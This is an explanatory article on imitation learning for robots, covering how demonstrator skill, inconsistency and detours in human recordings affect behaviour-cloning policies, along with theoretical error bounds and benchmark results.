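# Human demonstrators and the quality of the data that imitation learning copies

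## Imitation learning and the people it copies

**Imitation learning** trains a machine to do a task by having it reproduce what people did in recorded examples. Engineers use it for tasks that are easy to show but hard to program, such as steering along a road, folding a shirt or fitting one part into another. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) brings together several names roboticists have used for it, including learning from demonstration and programming by demonstration. The person whose actions are recorded is called the demonstrator, or the operator if that person is driving a robot.

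A small, well-studied case is Square, a task in which a simulated robot arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Both the grasp and the fitting take some precision. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, collected human attempts by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while the system records its sensor readings and movements. One experienced operator supplied 200 attempts. A deliberately uneven group of six, with two experienced operators, two adequate ones and two inexperienced ones, supplied 50 each. The recordings contain the position of the gripper and its fingers, the exact position of the nut, and images from one camera outside the arm and one on its wrist.

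### From recordings to a policy

Each recording is a **demonstration**, a sequence that pairs what the robot observed at each moment with what the demonstrator did. For the large models that now control many robots, the demonstration also includes a written instruction stating the goal, as *LA4VLA* (2026) describes. A learning algorithm uses a set of demonstrations to derive a **policy**, a rule that takes an observation and returns an action. The policy has to work for nut positions that nobody demonstrated, since no operator can cover them all.

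**Behaviour cloning** is the simplest way to get a policy. It treats the demonstrations as worked examples, with the observation as the question and the demonstrator's action as the answer, and fits the policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible (the loss) like this:

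$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here *D* is the set of recorded pairs, *s* is the situation, *a* is the action the demonstrator took in it, and *θ* is the adjustable numbers inside the policy *π*. Training adjusts these numbers to maximize the probability that the policy gives to what the person did, averaged over every recorded moment.

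The training loss does not depend on whether the nut ended up on the rod. It gives a second of hovering over the table the same weight as the second in which the nut goes on, and it treats an operator's mistakes as correct actions. Mandlekar and colleagues found that, because the loss is only a proxy for the success rate, a policy's success could change considerably from one round of training to the next, and choosing the version with the lowest loss on held-out data could mean passing over a better one.

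The method is still in everyday use. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) describes vision-language-action models as trained with the same objective, maximum likelihood on a set of expert recordings. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

Once training ends, the policy acts alone, and its actions determine what it observes next. If it closes the gripper slightly off centre, the nut hangs at an angle that no demonstrator ever brought to the rod. The policy has no similar example to draw on, so its next movement will probably be worse. **Distribution shift** is the gap between the situations in the demonstrations and those the policy's own actions lead to. Belkhale and colleagues point out that a small error can cause a disproportionately large change in situation, and that random noise in the system adds to the drift at every step. Theorists have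 derived bounds on how fast such errors can grow. The errors grow because the training loss keeps the policy close to the demonstrator only in situations the demonstrator visited, so if a careful operator never tilts the nut, the demonstrations don't show how to straighten it.

### Performing, correcting, watching

A demonstrator who is recorded performing a task makes every decision from start to finish. The recording therefore contains a human action at each moment, in the situations that the demonstrator's own actions lead to.

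Someone who corrects a running policy lets it work and takes over when it goes wrong. This takeover, called an intervention, produces a shorter stretch of human action than a full demonstration, and it starts from a situation the policy created. Ordinary demonstrations don't show what a person would do in such situations, and a line of methods going back to the DAgger algorithm depends on collecting this data. By choosing when to take over, the corrector also determines which mistakes enter the data and how far each has progressed by then.

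Someone who supervises a policy that seldom needs correcting produces hardly any actions. The recordings consist mostly of the policy's own movements, and the person contributes only judgments of which attempts worked and which failed. Chernova and Thomaz describe an early form in which a trainer uses a remote control to send positive or negative feedback while the robot practises. They consider it an advantage that the trainer need not know exactly how to do the task, and that learning does not require the trainer's undivided attention. But if the training procedure treats silence as approval, an inattentive trainer may approve mistakes without noticing them.

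A recent robot model from the company Physical Intelligence draws on all of this. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then ran it on particular jobs, such as making espresso or folding laundry, labelled each attempt by its outcome, and had experts take over by teleoperation to correct some of its mistakes. They used the outcomes to train a second network to estimate how close an attempt is to success. They used its estimates to mark each recorded action as better or worse than expected, then trained the model on both kinds of action, with the mark as an additional input.

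The researchers went beyond demonstrations because an imitating policy can at best perform as well as its data. On some of the hardest tasks, the extra practice more than doubled the number of jobs done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One espresso run lasted 13 hours, during which a person watching would have had little to do.

### Four ways to be a poor example

An operator can fail at the task, dropping the nut or landing it beside the rod. Unless somebody labels or removes the recording, behaviour cloning will fit the policy to it as it would to a success. Mandlekar and colleagues built a diagnostic set for an easier task, moving a drink can from one bin to another, with one successful and one failed attempt from each starting position. Plain behaviour cloning reached 64% success when trained on this set, against 95% when trained on the 200 attempts of the single experienced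 operator. The sets differ in more than the failures, so the gap is only a rough sign of the harm failures do. Failed attempts can still be useful. Chernova and Thomaz report work by Grollman and Billard, who used failed human demonstrations to guide a robot's own trials towards something that succeeded.

Other attempts succeed clumsily. The weaker operators' recordings of the nut task were longer, and unskilled operators in general move jerkily and miss grasps. A label that records only success does not capture these faults, because the nut still reaches the rod. Belkhale and colleagues explain that pauses and stray movements make it harder for the learner to work out what the demonstrator does in a given situation. If an operator sometimes stops to think above the nut, the recordings will contain two different actions for nearly the same picture, usually moving down but sometimes staying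 still.

Skilled people also differ in method. One operator may approach the nut from the left and another from the right, and each recording is fine on its own. But if a policy can represent only one best guess with some spread around it, training it on both recordings can make it settle between the two approaches, where there may be no usable grasp. The problem comes from the combination of data and learner. Belkhale and colleagues note that policies able to represent several distinct options handle such data better.

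A demonstrator may act on information the learner never receives. Chernova and Thomaz describe a teacher who looks at something behind a robot whose cameras face forward. The robot may then be unable to learn the task correctly, however skilful the teaching. A few researchers have addressed this by having the teacher work from a screen that shows only the robot's camera picture.

Memory causes the same problem, though less obviously. An operator who has just missed the nut on one side will try the other, while a policy that receives only the current observation has no record of the miss. When Mandlekar and colleagues used a policy that keeps a history of observations, success on the nut task rose from 79% to 84% with the single operator's data, and from 53% to 78% with data from the group of six. The larger gain on the group's data suggests that history also helps the policy distinguish the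 operators' methods, so the figures do not isolate the effect of missing information.

In 1995 Kaiser and colleagues named five sources of poor demonstrations, which Chernova and Thomaz repeat: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, a wrongly specified intention, and a scenario too limited to generalise from. The last is a problem of coverage. Even when every recording is clean, the set can leave out examples the policy will need, which is how distribution shift begins.

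### From ALVINN to the models of 2026

The first well-known system to learn steering from a driver had both problems, thin coverage and human lapses. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained the original version on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with the correct steering direction, rather than on human driving. This version drove a 400-metre path through the woods on campus at about 3.5 miles per hour. But generating the images took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on gentle artificial bends did badly on a sharp real one.

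Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training a network to steer a van by copying a human driver. The network received the camera picture, reduced to 30 by 32 points, and learned to output the direction in which the driver was steering at that moment. After about five minutes of training, with the person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had never encountered.

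But the driver kept to the middle of the road, so he never showed the network how to get back there. Pomerleau created the missing examples with software that shifted each picture sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and adjusted the steering direction to match.

The network trained on a rolling store of 200 pictures. Each update removed the ten pictures that the network already handled best, so that long straight stretches would not crowd out the bends. This rule alone would have accumulated the driver's mistakes, because the network never learns to fit a picture paired with a momentary steering error. Pomerleau therefore removed five more pictures at random in each update.

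The amount of training data and the number of people producing it both grew enormously between ALVINN and the models of 2026. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) compares robots with language models. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and a cloned robot policy learns by predicting the operator's next action. In both cases, training compares the prediction with what a person actually wrote or did. But writers had filled the internet with text before anyone wanted it for training, and OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of it. No comparable stock of robot recordings exists. Every hour of teleoperation requires a robot and a paid operator, the controls are clumsy, and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of what operators record is useful.

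Nvidia's GR00T 2, a robot model that the company presented in November 2026, works around the shortage mostly by learning from recordings of people who are not operating robots. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) puts the model's training data at 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by people at work, 10,184 hours with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperated robots, so robot operators supplied about 5% of the hours.

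After such preparation, a model can learn a new task from very few demonstrations. Docca (2026), writing for Nvidia in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports an average success rate of 71% over 50 tasks with one demonstration of each, and 95% with five. Nvidia had picked the 50 from tasks on which the model already succeeded more than 80% of the time after five demonstrations, so it may well do worse on an arbitrary new task. A set of five also leaves little room for a clumsy recording, which would be a fifth of everything the model receives about that particular task.

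At 95%, the person beside the robot now mostly watches for failed attempts, since the demonstrations for a task last under three minutes in total. Some failures are hard to spot. According to Infobae, Nvidia's researchers acknowledge that the model itself sometimes misses small errors, such as a screw left half turned.

Lapses of attention affect the data differently when a person supervises a task instead of performing it. A performer's lapse is recorded as a bad movement, which somebody can later find and remove. If a supervisor misses a half-turned screw, the record shows no human movement at that point, and the attempt may be used in the next round of training as a success. Experiments on monitoring have found that people detect rare events less well the longer they watch.

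## How flaws in demonstrations become flaws in behaviour

A policy can fail by copying a bad movement faithfully, or by copying a good movement slightly wrong and ending up in a situation that nobody demonstrated. An operator's flaws contribute to both. Theorists have studied the second kind of failure for longer, and their results show why a small copying error can matter so much.

### How a small error rate compounds

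Suppose a policy trained by behaviour cloning performs a task of *T* steps, each scored from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations the demonstrator visits, the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's with probability *ε*, averaged over the steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting damage can grow with the square of *T*.

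As long as the policy has matched the demonstrator at every step so far, it is still in familiar territory and this error rate still applies. The chance that it has departed by any given step is at most the sum of the chances at all the steps, which is *Tε*. After a departure, the training loss puts no limit on what the policy does, so the worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The run has *T* steps, and at each of them the policy is off course with probability at most *Tε*, so

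$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J* is the expected total cost of a run, *π* is the learned policy and *π_E* is the demonstrator's own way of acting. A classifier with the same error rate that labelled *T* unrelated photographs would make only *Tε* mistakes, because a mistake on one photograph does not change the next.

The table shows this calculation for an error rate of one step in a thousand. The first two lengths, 150 steps for the experienced operator and 350 for the weakest pair, are roughly those Belkhale and colleagues report for recordings of the nut task.

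| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps if each mistake stays isolated | Expected wrong steps if the policy never recovers from its first mistake | Upper bound, *T*²*ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.15 | 10.8 | 22.5 |
| 350 | 0.35 | 54.9 | 122.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The third column assumes that mistakes are equally likely at every step. The bound is about twice as high because it allows for mistakes that cluster at the start. A policy that gets the first move wrong 15% of the time and is perfect afterwards also has an average error rate of 0.1% over 150 steps, but its expected loss is 22.5 steps if a wrong first move ruins the whole run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems produce quadratic growth, so no better general bound exists when only *ε* is known about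 the policy. The loss can't exceed the length of the task, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of *T* and *T*²*ε*.

A poor demonstrator can raise every quantity on the right-hand side. Clumsy demonstrations increase *J*(*π_E*), the cost of the behaviour being copied. Slow ones increase *T*. In the table, the weaker operators' longer recordings alone multiply the expected loss by about five. Inconsistent demonstrations are harder to fit, which increases *ε*.

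### When copying goes better than the bound, and when it goes worse

The quadratic bound takes *ε* as given, but the choice of training loss affects how errors are spread over a run. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with the usual logarithmic loss. This loss adds up over a whole demonstration, so minimizing it amounts to estimating how probable each entire run is. Foster and colleagues could therefore bound the chance that a run contains any disagreement at all, instead of bounding the error at one step and multiplying it up. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − *δ*

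$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here *J* is total reward, so higher is better. *R* is the largest total reward a run can earn, *n* is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. With a million candidate policies, 2,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, the policy falls short by at most about 8% of *R*, however long the task is. If every step earns its own reward, *R* grows with the task's length *T*, but the loss then grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*².

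Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The policy's shortfall did not grow as they lengthened the task. Their demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which behave more consistently than people.

The guarantee also holds only if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Nearly all practical systems meet the second condition, but a human demonstrator can break the first by acting on something the cameras do not record.

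When the demonstrator's actions vary, the guaranteed limit on the policy's shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues showed that this penalty depends only on variation that changes the expected outcome. An operator who occasionally fumbles adds to the penalty, but one who alternates between two equally good grasps does not, provided the policy can represent both.

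All of this concerns copying the demonstrator as recorded, slips included. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked what it takes to match the same demonstrator without the slips. In its model, the demonstrator takes the intended action with probability 1 − *η* at each step and a stray one with probability *η*. A learner that has only the recordings may then need about (1 − *η*)^−(*T*+2) times as many demonstrations, where *T* is the number of steps in the task. At a slip rate of 1%, this factor is about 4.6 for a 150-step task and 34 for a 350-step one. At 5%, it is about 2,400 and 70 million. One way to understand these numbers is that recordings without slips become very rare. At a 5% slip rate, only about one 150-step run in 2,200 has none.

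These are worst cases, but Sriraman and colleagues also produced the failure in an experiment. They trained small language models to add 31 numbers (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) by copying a teacher model's written steps. The teacher had a 20% chance of an error at each token, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens. Behaviour cloning learned nothing from this teacher, even after more than a million examples, although it had learned faster than any other method from a clean one. In a new method, the same faulty teacher supplied the next token at each point of the learner's own attempts, and the learner reached perfect accuracy. Two standard methods of the same general kind failed.

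The error rate *ε* counts an action as either the same as the demonstrator's or different. This makes sense for moves in a board game, but a robot policy that outputs gripper displacements in millimetres will practically never match the demonstrator exactly, so *ε* is 1 and the bound is useless. The natural replacement is the size of the error, but Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5%, for example, a tenth of a millimetre would become about 15 centimetres after 150 steps.

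This result holds even for a smooth, perfectly consistent demonstrator and a stable system, where disturbances die out if left alone. The proof considers two possible systems that fit the recordings equally well. The demonstrator's corrections stabilise the system they were made for but would destabilise the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. A smooth policy that does imitate the demonstrator will destabilise one of the two systems, and small errors in that system will then compound. If the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in errors.

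Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around the result for stable systems. In their simulation, plain cloning with a squared loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces each action by gradually refining random noise, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time (action chunking) improved it further. They had built the test system to be hard, and sending it no commands eventually worked better than every learned policy.

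*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) suggests that chunking helps because the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's actions from past situations, and not, as is usually thought, because it makes fewer decisions that could go wrong. In the paper's analysis, the error of a policy that acts one step at a time can double at every step. With chunks of *k* actions, the error grows over a task of *T* steps by at most the order of (*k* + 1)^(*T*/*k*), or about 1.32 times per step when *k* is 8. But a policy that still decides at every step, using an observation from several steps earlier, gets the same improvement.

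Changing the recordings can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors compound only to a limited extent in plain behaviour cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator's corrections keep the system steady. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise combines chunking with deliberately exploratory recordings.

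### A definition of data quality

People often judge a set of demonstrations by the operator's skill or by how many different situations it contains. Belkhale and colleagues propose to judge it by how closely the resulting policy stays to the demonstrator's situations:

$$Q(\mathcal{D};\pi_E,A) = -D_f(\rho_{\pi},\rho_{\pi_E}), \qquad \pi = A(\mathcal{D})$$

*D* is the set of demonstrations, and *A* is the learning algorithm that turns it into the policy *π*. *ρ* is the distribution of situations that arise under a given policy. *D_f* measures how far apart two of these distributions are and is zero when they are identical, so the highest possible quality is zero.

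On this definition, the quality of a recording depends on the algorithm that learns from it and the other recordings used with it. A set of recordings that is too small on its own can be sufficient with a hundred more. The definition also leaves out the demonstrator's competence. If an operator drops the nut every time and the policy copies this perfectly, the data is of the highest possible quality. Quality in this sense measures only whether the policy will do what the demonstrator did, so somebody still has to check whether the demonstrated behaviour is worth copying.

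Their Theorem 4.1 connects this to individual actions. With *T* for the number of steps, as before, it reads

$$D_{KL}(\rho_{\pi},\rho_{\pi_E}) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(T-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^t_{\pi}}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand side is the distribution shift. *D_KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one choice of *D_f*. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under two distributions. The divergence inside the square brackets, called the **action divergence**, compares the policy's choice of actions in situation *s* with the demonstrator's. 𝔼 averages this over *ρ^t*, the situations the policy is in at step *t*, and *T* − *t* is the number of steps remaining.

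The proof bounds the gap between where the policy is and where the demonstrator would be at each step. The gap grows from one step to the next by at most the divergence between their actions, because a given action has the same effect whoever takes it. Both start from the same place, so the gap at any step is at most the sum of the divergences before it. A divergence at the first step therefore counts towards the gap at all *T* later steps, and one at the last step counts once.

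In a 150-step task, the first action has 150 times the weight of the last in the theorem's formula. By this measure, an operator who starts with a different reach each time does more damage than one who fidgets at the end. But the theorem is about drift, and success can depend on the final movement. Lowering the nut a few millimetres off the rod fails the task, even though that error has almost no weight in the formula.

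The average also covers the situations the policy reaches, and the divergence has no upper limit in situations that were not recorded. This is why the recordings need variety, and Belkhale and colleagues show that the source of that variety matters.

### Why more varied situations do not always help

The same action in the same situation does not always have the same result. A nut may slip a little in the gripper, or the robot's arm may overshoot. Belkhale and colleagues call the range of possible next situations **transition diversity**. When it is high, the operator often has to deal with small surprises, and the recordings show how they do it.

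With few demonstrations, though, variety spreads them thin. Belkhale and colleagues calculate the chance that the policy's next situation falls close to one in the recordings, assuming bell-shaped noise and a policy that copies perfectly:

$$P = 1-\big(1-\operatorname{erf}(r/2\sigma)^d\big)^N$$

*r* is the largest distance that counts as close, *σ* is the size of the noise, *d* is how many numbers describe the situation, *N* is how many next situations were recorded, and erf is a standard function related to the bell curve. With *d* = 3, *r* equal to *σ* and ten recordings, the chance is 78%. Doubling the noise cuts it to 19%, and with the noise still doubled, a hundred recordings raise it to 88%.

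Belkhale and colleagues found the same rise and fall on the nut task. They used a hand-written program as the demonstrator so that they could control the noise exactly. They disturbed the arm during the recordings at five increasing levels and trained policies on 200 demonstrations from each. When they tested these policies with very little disturbance, success rose from 56% at the lowest level to 70% and 68% at the next two, then fell to 47% and 31%.

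They then added the noise to the demonstrator's chosen actions instead, at a level that produced about the same variety of situations. The difference is that the recording now lists the jitter as part of what the demonstrator meant to do. In tests with a moderate disturbance, the success rates were:

| Source of the variety | 50 demonstrations | 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances to the arm | 70% | 82% |
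| Jitter in the demonstrator's actions | 49% | 73% |

Counting the situations covered would give the two rows about the same score. The operator should therefore act consistently while conditions vary, for instance because a colleague nudges the nut between attempts. In a simpler task, steering a dot round an obstacle, disturbances even compensated for a demonstrator's jitter. With ten demonstrations, they raised the success rate from 78–89%, depending on the amount of jitter, to 95–100%.

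Consistency is hard to measure in human data. Belkhale and colleagues estimated it from how much actions varied in similar situations. By this measure, the weakest operators on the nut task were slightly more consistent than the experienced operator, even though they gripped different parts of the nut. The measure compares actions at single moments, so it mostly doesn't capture such differences in method.

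### What averaging removes and what it keeps

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats the averaging of distinct strategies as a separate problem from distribution shift. Averaging can produce a bad action even in a situation that the demonstrations cover well. The effect is easiest to calculate for a policy that outputs a single action and is trained on the squared loss, the average of (*a* − *a_i*)² over the recorded actions *a_i*. The action that minimizes this loss is the mean of the recorded actions.

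Suppose a robot is heading straight for a post. One operator steers 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right, equally often. A policy that always steers left matches half the recordings and is 60 degrees off on the rest, so its mean squared error is 1,800. A policy that drives straight on is 30 degrees off every time, and its mean squared error is only 900. Minimising this error therefore produces a policy that hits the post. More recordings from the same two operators don't change this, and if 60% of the recordings go left, the policy steers just 6 degrees to the left.

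A policy that can represent both ways around a post avoids hitting it, because either way works. Representing both options helps less when only one is right. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a study by the robot maker AgiBot, gives the example of two robots whose joint sensors disagree by 4 degrees, so for the same picture one records a joint angle of 30 degrees and the other records 34. Training with a squared loss leads to the average, 32, which is wrong for both robots. A diffusion policy can learn both values, but it may still pick the wrong one if nothing in its input identifies the robot it is running on.

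Averaging reduces the effect of random wobble. Suppose the right movement is 10 millimetres, and the operators' hands vary around it with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres. The mean of *N* recordings is then typically off by 4/√*N* millimetres, which is 2 millimetres for four recordings, 0.4 for a hundred and 0.1 for 1,600. This fits the nut experiment, where jitter in the demonstrator's actions led to results 20 points worse than disturbances to the arm did with 50 demonstrations, and 9 points worse with 200.

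Now suppose that 40% of the recordings contain the same mistake, a movement of 15 millimetres instead of 10. A policy that learns the mean would move about 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 millimetres. That 2-millimetre error remains whether there are a hundred recordings or a hundred thousand. A policy that can represent both movements would make the mistake about 40% of the time. Collecting more of the same data averages out random errors from unsteady hands, but a habit that many operators share stays in the policy until somebody removes it from the recordings or changes whatever caused it.

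### Detours that the robot keeps

AgiBot tested this on a real two-armed robot, whose right arm had to pick up a block and put it down before the left arm did the same. It trained four versions of π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on 100 demonstrations each. In the four sets, 0%, 20%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations contained detours and pauses like those operators produce when the controls lag or the arm cannot comfortably reach. On average, the wrist travelled 33% further in these flawed demonstrations than in the clean ones, and the motion had about 1.8 times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

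| Share of demonstrations with detours | Wrist path, demonstrations (m) | Wrist path, policy (m) | Jerk, demonstrations (rad/s³) | Jerk, policy (rad/s³) | Policy's time to finish (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 0.94 | 3.29 | 3.23 | 25.3 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 3.82 | 3.28 | 28.6 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 1.06 | 4.73 | 3.98 | 29.5 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.13 | 5.46 | 4.21 | 32.6 |

Paths in the worst set of demonstrations were 0.215 metres longer than in the cleanest set. The policy trained on the worst set followed a path 0.194 metres longer than the policy trained on the cleanest, so it reproduced about 90% of the added distance. It reproduced only about 45% of the added jerk. The policy trained on the highest share of detours took 29% longer to finish than the policy trained on clean data, mostly because it travelled further and waited more.

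Jerky movements come at different moments in different recordings and partly cancel, while a needlessly long path survives if enough recordings share it. This explanation is loose, since π0.5 does not simply output an average action, but it suggests that smoothing the recordings would leave most of the wasted movement in place.

Jerk was also a poor early warning sign. With 20% detours, the policy's jerk had hardly changed, but the run already took 3.3 seconds longer. The model plans its movements in chunks, and the mismatch in speed between one chunk and the next had risen from 0.36 to 0.58 of the speed before the switch. AgiBot's researchers conjecture that pauses and corrections pair similar situations with different actions, which makes consecutive plans less consistent, but they have not tested this.

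The experiment covers one task, one policy model and one way of representing actions, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their data-quality results come from a single training run. The 90% figure may well be different for another robot or model, and small differences between neighbouring rows, such as 28.6 and 29.5 seconds, could be chance. The overall increase is less likely to be chance, because path length and finishing time both rose at every step.

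## How much the demonstrator's skill matters

In AgiBot's experiment, the researchers decided how many demonstrations contained detours, but in ordinary data collection that depends on the operator. Mandlekar and colleagues measured the operator's effect in robomimic, the benchmark that includes the nut task. For both that task and the easier drink-can task, they trained a separate policy on the 100 demonstrations from each of the three pairs in their mixed-skill group of six operators.

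| Task and learner | Inexperienced pair | Adequate pair | Experienced pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut, plain behaviour cloning | 22.0% | 27.3% | 58.7% |
| Nut, policy with memory | 39.3% | 45.3% | 66.0% |
| Can, plain behaviour cloning | 56.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| Can, policy with memory | 92.0% | 95.3% | 99.3% |

With plain behaviour cloning, the policy placed the nut 2.7 times as often when it learned from the experienced pair of demonstrators as when it learned from the inexperienced pair, a gap of 37 percentage points. Giving the policy memory of past observations reduced the gap to 27 points. On the easier can task, memory reduced it from 27 points to 7, so the demonstrators' skill mattered much less there once the policy had memory.

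The adequate pair's demonstrations of the nut task averaged 265 steps, about halfway between the inexperienced pair's 357 and the experienced pair's 185. But policies trained on them did only about 5 points better than those trained on the inexperienced pair's, so speed is only a rough guide to the value of a demonstration. Each group had just two people, so one operator's habits could also account for much of any difference between groups. The operators controlled the simulated arm with smartphones from tens to thousands of miles away, and some may have had slower connections.

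### Why 300 demonstrations did worse than 200

On the nut task, plain behaviour cloning succeeded 79% of the time when trained on the single experienced operator's 200 demonstrations, but only 53% of the time when trained on the 300 from the group of six, even though the policies trained on the larger set had 500 steps to finish instead of 400. Mandlekar and colleagues attribute the difference to poor demonstrations and to differences in method between operators.

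The first problem is worse than the number of demonstrations suggests, because behaviour cloning weights all recorded moments equally and slow demonstrations contain more of them. The inexperienced pair supplied a third of the mixed demonstrations but about 44% of the recorded moments, judging by the average lengths. The experienced pair supplied only about 23% of the moments.

There is also some evidence for the second problem. The memory model normally outputs a mixture of several possible actions. When the researchers made the model output a single best action instead, its success rate on the mixed data fell considerably, in the worst case by 58% of its former level.

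Adding memory to the policy narrowed the gap in success rate between learning from proficient operators and learning from mixed ones. The gap fell to 6 points on the nut task and disappeared on the can task, where the policy always succeeded with either dataset. But on a harder task, in which one arm passes a hammer to the other, the policy with memory and camera images as input succeeded 72% of the time after learning from proficient operators and 42% after learning from mixed ones. Operators worked in pairs to collect the data for this task. Experienced pairs took 461 steps on average and inexperienced pairs 778, but pairs with one of each still took 734.

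### Whether newer policies still need skilled operators

Diffusion policies, which came into use after the 2021 benchmark, should reduce the harm to performance from mixing operators' data, but they don't improve poor demonstrations. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion policies on data from 18 novices and 4 experts. Each person made 100 attempts to put a mug in a box with a simulated robot hand that copied their hand movements. The researchers kept only the successes and trained every policy on 100 of them, so any remaining difference between policies had to come from how people succeeded.

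They also varied what the novices saw. One group saw the robot hand itself, as the experts did. The second saw only 11 points marking its fingertips and joints, and the third saw the same points with the thumb and index finger highlighted. One version of the policies observed the scene through a depth camera and the robot's joint readings, and the other observed only the 11 points on the hand and two on the mug. The table gives the results, with the policies' success rates after 400 steps (20 seconds). Variation in jerk is the standard deviation across attempts, divided by the mean.

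| Operators and what they saw | Operators' success | Variation in wrist jerk | Policy observing the scene | Policy observing the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, whole hand | 53% | 0.35 | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all points highlighted | 59% | 0.30 | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index highlighted | 74% | 0.25 | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, whole hand | 90% | 0.24 | 62% | 70% |

Among people who saw the whole hand, the experts' data raised the success rate by 14 points with either policy. The gap is smaller than the one robomimic found on the nut task, but the tasks and groups of people are too different to credit the newer policies with the smaller gap. The experts included the paper's first author, and all the training data came from the same few people, so another four experts might give a different result. After the researchers adapted the scene-based policies to a real robot with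 five extra demonstrations, the policies succeeded in five to seven of ten trials. The one trained on expert data succeeded in six, but ten trials are too few to detect a 14-point difference.

Among the novices, the third group succeeded most often and varied their wrist movements about as little as the experts did. Yet the scene-based policy did worst with their data. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that operators rely on what they see, so actions that are consistent given the operator's view can be inconsistent given what the policy observes. Action divergence also depends on what the policy can observe. However, each novice group had only six people, and the differences between their policies may be due to chance.

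### Stated experience is a weak guide

A company can ask people about their experience before recording them, but the answers help only a little. In *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration*, Rana, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited nine people. Three had never used a robot, three had worked with robots in other ways, and three had already taught robots by guiding the arm by hand. All nine guided an arm through tasks such as closing a box lid and drawing an S. The researchers trained four kinds of learner on each person's demonstrations, ran the robot 720 times and had online workers rate the videos.

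Ratings rose with the demonstrator's experience for all four learners, but only the difference between the least and most experienced groups was statistically significant. The workers also marked the robot as inefficient more often when it had learned from the least experienced people. The middle group did nearly as well as the top one, so Rana and colleagues suggest that knowing about robots in general may matter more than practice at guiding an arm. The evidence for this is weak, because the middle group didn't differ significantly from the novices either. Participants could repeat a demonstration until they were satisfied, and only the last one counted, which may have hidden some of the novices' difficulties.

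In *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization* (Sakr, Li and colleagues, 2022), 27 people who had received no instructions guided a robot's arm to press buttons on two sides of a box. One side was easy to reach, but the other required them to steer the arm around the box without hitting it. The researchers trained a model on each set of nine demonstrations and tested it on the same nine buttons. They classed 12 people as fast adapters, because their demonstrations led to more than 80% success on the first day, and the other 15 as slow adapters.

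Six of the fast adapters reported earlier experience with robots, but so did four of the slow ones. A company that hired only the experienced people in this group would have hired those four slow adapters and turned away six fast ones.

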